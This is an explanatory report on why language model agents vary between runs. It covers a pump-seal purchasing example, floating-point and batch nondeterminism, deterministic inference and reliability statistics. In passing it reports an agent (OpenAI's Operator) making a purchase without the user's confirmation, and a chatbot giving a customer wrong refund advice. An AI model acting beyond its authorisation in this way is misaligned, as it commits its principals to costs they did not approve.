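# Run-to-run variability of language model agents and the limits of predictable delegation

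## What it means to delegate a task to a language model agent

A maintenance manager tells a language model agent to reorder 40 pump seals from an approved supplier, for no more than $5,000, by Friday. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. An agent combines such a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a catalogue search or an order form, over many steps. The manager has delegated the task in the ordinary sense, because the instruction sets a result and some limits and leaves the rest to the agent. But if the agent gets the same instruction again, it may choose a different supplier, pay a different price, or stop to ask a question.

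Some of that freedom is useful, and a manager who wanted to specify every click could use an ordinary script. But the instruction also has gaps that the manager probably never noticed. It doesn't specify whether the $5,000 includes freight, or whether the seals must arrive by Friday or only be ordered by then. Suppose a supplier quotes $121 a seal plus $190 for freight, which brings the seals to $4,840 and the whole order to $5,030. The agent will buy if it applies the cap only to the seals, but look elsewhere if it includes freight. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 small office tasks and found that vague requests made the details of the agents' actions less consistent from run to run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the vague tasks scored 0.52 and the clear ones 0.72.

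### How an agent works

An agent works in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent that buys pump seals can work the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the manager's request. From this prompt the model generates text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The text is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a catalogue search for "pump seal". The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

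Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of the cycle like this:

$$\text{state} \to \text{text} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{new state}$$

In each round, the model generates text, the harness extracts the action from it, and the observation is whatever comes back. The observation depends on the world as well as on the action. For example, the same stock query may return 12 seals on Monday and none on Wednesday. The next round starts from the new state. State is everything that later steps depend on, including the agent's context and memory and the condition of outside systems, such as the supplier's order book. A run is one execution of the task, from the instruction to the final state, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations.

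Two runs of the same task may start from different states. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that the later behaviour of an agent with lasting memory depends on stored task lists, permissions and the effects of its earlier actions. An agent that ordered seals last month may find that order in its notes and conclude that the company needs no more.

Much of this depends on the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists among its functions controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. The context window limits how much the model can see, and a long run can exceed it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops through a simulated year, five times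 each. Their harness dropped the oldest exchanges whenever the context reached 120,000 tokens, which happened 1,495 times in 90 runs. The agents could keep up to 20 notes outside the context, but they could no longer see anything from the dropped exchanges that they had not noted down. The pump-seal order is short enough to avoid most of this, unless the catalogue is very long.

The cycle ends with a message, which is separate from the work. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. Similarly, "I have ordered 40 seals" is text that the model generated. It usually matches the supplier's records, but the order exists only if the supplier's system has recorded it.

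### The pump-seal order, step by step

Purchasing agents of this kind are already being designed or used. *Flowr* (2026) describes one for supermarket chains that weighs suppliers' lead times, minimum quantities and past prices, drafts purchase orders and shows them to a person for approval. The pump-seal agent does the same work on a smaller scale, except that nobody checks the order before it goes out.

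| Step | What the agent does | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Find the part | Looks up which seal fits the pumps | Nothing to undo, though a wrong part number carries through to every later step |
| Check stock | Reads how many seals the company already has | Nothing to undo |
| Compare quotes | Reads prices, or writes to suppliers to ask for them | Reading changes nothing; the agent cannot unsend a message, but asking for a price does not commit the company to buy |
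| Place the order | Submits a purchase order to the supplier | The order, but only if the supplier agrees to cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Record it | Enters the order in the company's own books | The entry, unless someone has already acted on it |

Until the agent places the order, a bad run wastes little more than computing time. After that, the company has to pay for the mistaken order or ask the supplier to cancel it as a favour. A mistake in the record can also cause harm, because if the agent orders the seals but doesn't record the order, a colleague may buy another 40.

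A harness needs some way to tell these steps apart. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides four labels: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether the agent can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four. The labels are hints, and whoever runs the tool can set them wrongly. Even a correctly labeled order tool could be marked "not destructive" while it spends $5,000, because the standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones and a purchase order deletes nothing. The company therefore has to mark that step itself.

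### Determinism, consistency, accuracy and predictability

People who call agents unpredictable may mean that they lack any one of four properties. Determinism means that the same input always produces identical output. Consistency means that separate runs of a task reach the same result, even if the wording or the route differs. Accuracy means that the result is right. Predictability means that someone can tell in advance what will happen. An agent can have any one of these properties and lack another.

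Agents often behave consistently without behaving identically. Yagubyan's agents used simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call, so the differences between runs came from the models. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical). The arguments, the details filled in for each call, were less similar, at 0.69. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order. Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it had no significant relation to success. That is reasonable for tasks where the differences were in search phrases and date formats, but not for buying, where the quantity, supplier and price are also arguments and an error can result in an order for 400 seals instead of 40.

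Determinism guarantees only that identical input produces the same result. Hydari and Iqbal warn that it "is not the same thing as quality". If always taking the most probable next token leads an agent to order the wrong seal, it will order the wrong seal every time. Determinism also does not make the agent predictable, because people word the same request differently. If one manager writes "reorder 40 pump seals" and another writes "get us 40 more seals for the pumps", the results may differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that many models remain sensitive to such rewording.

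In Fan and colleagues' simulated shops, customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, and only the wording of the suppliers' messages varied. Outcomes were still inconsistent, with four of the 18 models going bankrupt in some of their five runs and surviving the others. Fan and colleagues attribute differences in outcome to the agent's policy rather than to chance. That makes sense when they compare one model with another, but differences between runs of the same model come largely from chance in the agent itself.

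An agent can also make the same mistake on every run. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that they had to answer by searching documents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, 61% of the errors fell on questions where the ten runs took at most two different paths and mostly ended in a wrong answer. For the older Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 25%. The 61% may be too high, since the scoring rejected some correct answers over trivial differences such as "and" in place of "&". Still, the pattern suggests that running an agent twice and comparing the results may miss many of its errors. If the catalogue lists a discontinued seal first and the agent always takes the first result, ten runs will agree on the wrong part. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on exam questions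 about a project management method, describes a similar problem. Scores barely changed over five runs, but a consistent model can still systematically misread restrictive wording. An agent ordering a part could misread "approved supplier" or "no more than $5,000" in the same way.

An accuracy figure does not show which tasks an agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the others, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The other may succeed or fail on any task, like an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with a performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, a pattern that a simple formula captures. Others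 fail in patterns that are hard to capture.

An agent can also be predictable without being consistent, as long as the important outcomes stay the same. Suppose two approved suppliers sell the same seal at the same price, and the agent picks either one about half the time. The manager can predict what Friday's order will cost and that it will go to an approved supplier, but not which one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability by outcomes that matter, such as performance and safety, and does not require anyone to foresee every step. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

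How well an agent's behavior can be predicted also depends on who is predicting it. An engineer with the records of a hundred runs can forecast more than a manager who has watched three, but the manager may feel just as able to predict what the agent will do. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that judged the sentiment of texts. When the program behaved more randomly, people predicted it less well but felt just as able to predict it. Explanations of the program's output changed how able people felt without making their predictions more accurate. People who felt more able did tend to predict better, but that feeling is still a poor reason to let an agent spend money unsupervised.

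### Where the variation comes from

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software usually draws one at random, so two runs can diverge at a single token that names a different tool or supplier. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that numerical effects on the server can cause differences even without the random draw. The service can also change between runs, through a new model or, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, through an update to the harness around an unchanged one. Within a run, an early error stays in the state, so an agent with the wrong part number may carefully compare quotes for a seal that does not fit.

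### Who needs to know in advance

The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. It needs predictability before the run starts, because that is when it sets the budget, draws up the list of suppliers and decides whether a person must approve the order. It needs more predictability if no one will approve the order. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, whose bad drafts take a manager only a minute to read, but is unacceptable when it works alone. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, so one good order last month is weak evidence about the next.

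The supplier is the counterparty, the party that deals with the principal's agent. It sees an order for 40 seals but not the instruction behind it, so it cannot check the price cap or what the manager meant. To decide whether to set stock aside and ship, it needs to know whether the company will stand by the order, which depends partly on the agent's legal authority. A counterparty can also be a customer. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of a man who bought a full-fare Air Canada ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a discount later. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

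Whoever pays when an order goes wrong needs a different forecast, of how often this will happen and how much it will cost. The payer may be the company, the supplier, an insurer or the provider, meaning the business that supplies the model or the agent product. OpenAI was the provider when its Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues also list. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* ties liability to whether any diligent method could have predicted the harm, whether or not the system's designers predicted it. Each party can foresee part of what the others may have to pay for. The provider may know that the model changed on Tuesday, the company knows which suppliers it has approved, and the supplier knows whether the seals have shipped.

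## Finding out why identical requests lead to different actions

Suppose the maintenance manager sends the pump-seal instruction on Monday and the agent orders from one approved supplier. On Tuesday a colleague at another plant sends the same words, and the agent chooses a different supplier and pays $300 more. The quickest way to find the cause is to compare the records of the two runs and find the first difference. If it is in the text the model received, such as a date or a price list, the inputs differed even though the instructions were the same. If the model received the same text both times but produced something different, the cause is in how the server generates text.

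### Compare the inputs first

The manager's sentence is only a small part of the prompt that the harness assembles. zansara, who blogs about generative AI, lists timestamps, tool calls, retrieved documents and hidden context among the reasons why requests that look identical may differ. For example, a supplier that needs four days can fill an order due "by Friday" if the request is made on Monday, but not if it is made on Tuesday. An agent that switches suppliers on Tuesday has behaved sensibly, and an engineer who began by checking the random number generator would waste time.

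The agent may also have read a note on Tuesday about Monday's order, or the catalogue may have listed the suppliers in a different sequence. To detect such differences, the company needs a harness that saves the whole prompt and the settings for every model call, including which model answered. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for using that Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud, describes filters that block some requests about cybersecurity and life sciences, and a way to retry a blocked request on a different Claude model. A request for pump seals should not trigger the filters, but a harness that retries automatically can switch models in the middle of a run without anyone noticing.

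If the saved prompts and settings match, the engineer can send the same prompt to the model ten times, with the order tool disconnected so that the test doesn't order any seals. If the replies differ, the variation comes from generation.

### How chance picks the next token

For every token that could come next, the model computes a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

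$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks that token directly, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose the agent has compared quotes and the model is about to name a supplier. Only two tokens are in play: the one that begins supplier A's name, with a score of 2.00, and the one that begins supplier B's, with 1.98. With two candidates, only the difference between the scores matters:

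$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.02/T}}$$

At temperature 1 this gives A 50.5% and B 49.5%, so two runs will name different suppliers about half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 barely helps, because A gets only 55%. Even at 0.01, B wins about one time in eight. At temperature 0, A wins every time, as long as each supplier's score is the same in every run.

If the temperature was above 0 and nobody fixed the random draws, sampling is enough to explain the different suppliers, and the engineer doesn't need to look for another cause. Some services let a user fix the draws with a seed, a number from which the software derives all its random choices. Even with a fixed seed, the same draw can select a different token if the scores shift slightly. At temperature 0 there is no draw, so a seed makes no difference, as zansara points out.

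### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. With three digits, 1,230 plus 4 is 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different results when added in 10,000 random orders.

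A model computes each of its scores through a very large number of additions. Many models run in BF16, a compact format with so few digits that the values just below 2 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.98 and 2.00 are separated by only about three steps. Between 16 and 32 the steps are 0.125, so two scores that differ by 0.02 will usually round to the same number.

Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition would change between runs, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that the usual explanation, parallel processing, is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, the order changes because a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most of these models, has many cores working at once. If each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed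 this. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical results every time. The calculations that generate text do not use additions whose order depends on timing, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to make full use of the chip, and the set of requests in the batch changes. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums by itself, but in a small one some cores would sit idle, so the kernel divides a single long sum among several cores and combines the partial results at the end. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The manager's request may get slightly different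 scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though the content of the other users' requests doesn't affect it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the variety therefore came from later differences among the 992.

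The remedy is batch invariance, meaning that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server handles with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored items into four equal parts to occupy four cores, while the new one always cuts them into blocks of 256, with a shorter last block, however many cores are free. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the new kernels, compared with 26 seconds without them. A better version of one kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

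The effect is smaller on tasks with short, definite answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. An engineer who tests too little can miss the effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that some groups of batch sizes give identical results when a model generates text, but that these groups become rarer as the text gets longer. Two matching replies to a short prompt are therefore weak evidence of how consistently an agent will behave when its prompt grows with every step.

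### How much rounding changes the answers

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a NeurIPS paper, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 30 competition mathematics problems. Across the setups, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length, so the best and worst setups were further apart than that.

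With only 30 problems, though, a single answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point even though more than 90% of its answers diverged in wording, so most of those divergences evidently didn't affect whether the answer was correct. An ordinary model of the same size, which does not write out long reasoning, varied by 1.7 points in accuracy and about 200 tokens in length on the competition problems. Reasoning models write much more, so rounding has more chances to change the output, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of percentages corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in score, which is a single BF16 step for scores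 between 16 and 32.

Yuan and colleagues mistakenly attribute the variation to parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this error by quoting a sentence that appears in the Yuan paper. The error does not undermine the measurements, which compared whole setups and did not depend on what happened inside the chip. A more serious limit is that all four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

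A format with more digits greatly reduces divergence. In FP32, which uses twice as many bits as BF16, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. Yuan and colleagues also offer LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. A company that wants to reproduce a run has to keep the same format, because *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that switching formats can also change a model's output at temperature 0.

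### Where reproducible inference is available in 2026

In 2026, companies can get identical outputs mainly from software they run themselves. Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, each have a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which its developers have tested it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that, like vLLM's, is off by default. Both programs can reproduce text sampled at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed.

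The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the setup. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, measured a moderate slowdown with a small model on one GPU and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs under realistic traffic, and both programs slowed down much more. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but stops the server from switching between them according to the batch.

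| Method | Cost compared with standard settings | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, 2025 | 42 seconds instead of 26 | 1,000 short texts, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% more time on average | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes, 2026 | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token | Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs |
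| Detent, 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token | The same models and GPUs |

For seals due on Friday, generating text at a tenth of the speed would hardly matter. Slower generation matters more to whoever runs the server, because each GPU handles fewer requests. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism slowed down every other request in its batch, and total output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. But the Chinese lab DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its V4 model from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead they add to text generation negligible.

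A deterministic mode may still not deliver identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes by comparing the raw scores from each bit by bit. The tests varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server reads a long prompt, whether the model had generated a passage or was reading it back, and whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request. The last three matter for agents, which send long prompts that mostly repeat the previous one. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so a company should check that list before it relies on the mode. The paper's own engine, also called Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of determinism and passed every test on seven models, but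 it currently runs on only one GPU.

Hosted services offer much less, and several no longer accept temperature 0. Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and AWS lists 1.0 as the only value that Fable 5.1 accepts. A user on OpenAI's forum posted an error message in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* showing that a GPT-5 model had rejected a temperature of 0.1 and allowed only 1. According to a user-compiled table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when the reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rules out that effort level for the newer model, so temperature 0 is probably unavailable there too.

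Setting a seed does not guarantee identical replies either. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises a best effort but warns that "determinism is not guaranteed". A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has since marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that replies often vary somewhat even when the seed and the server's reported configuration both match.

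Cohere's *Temperature* tells users that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested five hosted models with settings meant to make their output deterministic. It ran each model ten times on eight tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. A buyer should therefore test Cohere's claim before relying on it.

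If a company only needs the same answer to the same question, zansara suggests storing the first reply and returning it whenever the request is repeated. This would work for asking which seal fits a given pump, but it would be dangerous for placing orders, because the stored reply would not reflect today's price or the 40 seals that arrived last week.

### From one token to a different run

Most changed tokens have no consequences, as when the agent writes "purchase" instead of "buy" in a message. The dangerous changes occur where the model is deciding something the instruction left open. Suppose the agent again has the quote of $4,840 plus freight, and in both runs its written reasoning so far is "The $5,000 limit applies to the". Two candidates for the next token, "seals" and "total", are almost equally likely.

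In the first run, rounding leads the model to write "seals". It then reasons that $4,840 is under the limit and requests a call to the order tool. The supplier's system returns a confirmation, and the company has committed $5,030. In the second run, rounding leads the model to write "total". It then reasons that $5,030 is over the limit and requests another catalogue search, which returns three more suppliers. At the next step, the model reads a confirmation in the first run and a list of quotes in the second.

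After that, rounding hardly matters, because the prompts differ and even a deterministic server would give the two agents different replies. The agents may still reach similar outcomes, for instance if the second finds another approved supplier for $4,950 including freight, but the first has already placed its order.

Even rare near-ties can cause this. If rounding could flip one token in every 10,000, a run in which the model writes 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one flip. The true rate depends on the model and the task, and the measured variation between agent runs, which the next section covers, is a better guide than any such calculation. The first difference between the two records would be a single ordinary word, well before the tool calls that attracted attention. At temperature 1, the same split could occur without rounding, since "seals" and "total" would be almost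 equally likely to be drawn.

The company can guard against the result without knowing which token caused it. zansara recommends checking a model's output at the boundary of the system instead of trying to remove the randomness from the model. For the pump seals, the harness could add freight to the price and block the order if the total is above $5,000. The manager would first have to decide whether the limit includes freight, and that decision would also remove the near-tie.

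### What a replay can settle

Determinism is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the company runs its own model on a deterministic server and has saved the prompts, settings and seed, an investigator can reproduce the run token for token. The investigator has to give the model the recorded tool results, because prices will have changed and contacting the supplier again would buy another 40 seals. The investigator can then change one thing, such as adding "including freight" to the limit, and rerun the model. If the agent now rejects the quote, the added words made the difference. On an ordinary server, a single comparison would prove little, so the investigator would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each one placed the order.

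An exact replay needs the same setup as the original run. Qin and colleagues limit their guarantee to a fixed model and configuration, and do not extend it to other hardware, number formats or compiler versions. A company that expects to need replays therefore has to keep the model and software and have access to the same type of GPU. For many disputes a good log is enough, since it shows what the agent read and ordered, but a replay helps explain why the agent placed the order.

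Determinism does not guarantee the same choice when a request is reworded. The two suppliers have scores of 2.00 and 1.98, but if the manager adds "please" to the instruction, all the scores may shift a little, perhaps to 1.97 for A and 1.99 for B. A deterministic server at temperature 0 will then choose B every time. The choice is as sensitive as before, but it now depends on the manager's wording instead of other users' traffic. Ten test runs of the original request on this server would all choose A and hide how close the scores are, whereas ten runs at temperature 1 would probably have split between the suppliers. Even if the manager never changes the wording, the next order will have a new date, new prices and a different stock level, so its prompt will be untested.

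## Measuring how much an agent varies between runs

The company cannot test next month's pump-seal order in advance, but it can run the agent many times on one similar order and compare the results. This shows how often the agent gets orders of that kind right and how much its behavior varies between attempts. Even five successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time.

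### Setting up the repeats

Buying 40 seals twenty times would be expensive, so the company needs a test copy of the ordering system. Every run must start from the same state, with the same catalogue, prices, stock level and date, the same notes in the agent's memory, and no order left over from an earlier run. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 23 real business applications and restored them to a saved state before every run. They also locked the software versions, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts.

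The company should decide what counts as success before it looks at any results. For the seals, success could mean that the test system holds exactly one new order, placed by Friday with an approved supplier, for 40 of the right seal at no more than $5,000 including freight. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) graded agents this way on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They checked the records at the end of each run and counted the run as a failure if any required change was wrong or missing, or if the agent had changed anything else. Many failed runs had ended normally after valid-looking actions, so a company that only read the agent's closing message, or only checked that its tool calls went through, would have counted some of them as successes.

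Runs that never finish should be counted separately. *ARIA* (2026), which describes a system in which an agent tests car infotainment software, reports six test scenarios run five times each. Three of the six gave the same result every time. In the others, the agent rarely contradicted itself about whether the software had a bug, and most of the variation came from runs that hit a step limit or ran out of attempts before reaching a verdict. A purchasing agent that stops halfway may or may not have placed the order, so the company should check the order book after those runs too.

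Once the company knows how much the agent varies on an identical order, it can change one thing at a time, and the wording of the request is a good place to start. Rabanser and colleagues used a model to write five paraphrases of every task and measured how far the success rate fell.

### What to compare

Two runs can match in one respect and differ in another, so the company should compare outcomes, action sequences, arguments and costs separately. The outcome is whether the run met the definition of success.

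Yagubyan measures the similarity of two action sequences by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool calls into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches the catalogue, checks stock, gets quotes, places the order and records it, and another skips only the stock check, the lists differ by one deletion. The longer list has five steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

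Yagubyan compares the arguments of two calls by dividing the number of details they share by the number of distinct details in both calls together. If two orders agree on part number, quantity and delivery date but name different suppliers, they share three details out of five, which gives 0.6. Two orders that differ only in quantity, with 40 seals in one and 400 in the other, also score 0.6. Averaging over all arguments hides whether a difference is harmless or expensive, so the company should compare the part, quantity, supplier and price of a purchase individually.

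Resource use covers money, time and the number of model and tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, and give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. They count only successful runs, because a run that fails early uses few resources without completing the task.

### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

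Suppose the agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, and the runs are independent. Two measures describe what happens over $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a set of tasks, each measure is the average over the tasks.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and the company has to estimate both measures from $m$ runs of which $c$ succeeded. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard formulas, which for a single task are:

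$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The second formula gives the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If eight out of ten runs succeeded, there are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 56 of them contain no failure, so pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The same ten runs give a pass@3 of 100%, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success.

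Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over $T$ tasks of a quantity that is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

For one task, this score equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus 1. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time and the score is 0.64. The score is too high on average when it is calculated from few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, it scores 0.2 on average because small samples are often lopsided by chance.

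The measures matter most when agents with the same average success rate fail in different ways. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of runs across ten kinds of order. One is erratic and succeeds 90% of the time on every kind, while the other is patchy and always succeeds on nine kinds but never on the tenth.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
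| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that always fails on one kind of order is easier to delegate to than one that fails erratically, once the company knows which kind it is. But if the agent fails on pump seals and nobody has noticed, every seal order will go wrong, whereas another attempt can fix an erratic agent's failures.

### How many runs a claim needs

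If an agent fails a fraction $f$ of the time, the chance that it gets through $n$ runs without failing is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent completes twenty runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, so it could still be spoiling one order in seven. To rule out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence level, the company needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs in total if one fails. When no run has failed, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the upper bound.

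If the company runs one order 299 times, it learns only about that order. To make a claim about its purchasing in general, it should draw 299 different orders at random from its real ones and run each once. Even then the result is an average, and a kind of order that fails every time could be too rare to appear in the sample.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how repeated runs and different tasks contribute to the uncertainty. Suppose the company draws $M$ tasks at random from the kind it cares about and runs each one $N$ times. If $\rho$ is the agent's success rate on a task and $\tau^2$ is how much that rate varies between tasks, the variance of the measured average is

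$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks with more runs per task. With ten tasks and five runs each, the erratic agent's average has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, all from the second term. The patchy agent's has a standard error of 9.5 points, all from the first. With 100 runs per task, the erratic agent's standard error falls to about 1 point, but the patchy agent's stays at 9.5 because the company still doesn't know how common the kind of order it fails on is outside the ten tasks. Milletarì and Kundu add that more runs can't correct for a set of tasks that doesn't resemble the real work.

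If the company only wants to estimate the average, it does best to test many orders once each. But it has to repeat orders to tell the erratic agents from the patchy ones, because they look the same with one run per order. A reasonable plan is to run a wide range of orders a few times each, then run the expensive ones many more times.

Comparing agents is even harder when the difference between them is small. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the typical variation between runs on a set of 500 coding tasks. They calculate that, with this much variation, each agent would have to attempt all 500 tasks nine times to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. For a 1-point difference, each agent would have to attempt them 36 times, for a total of 18,000 runs per agent.

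### How much agents vary

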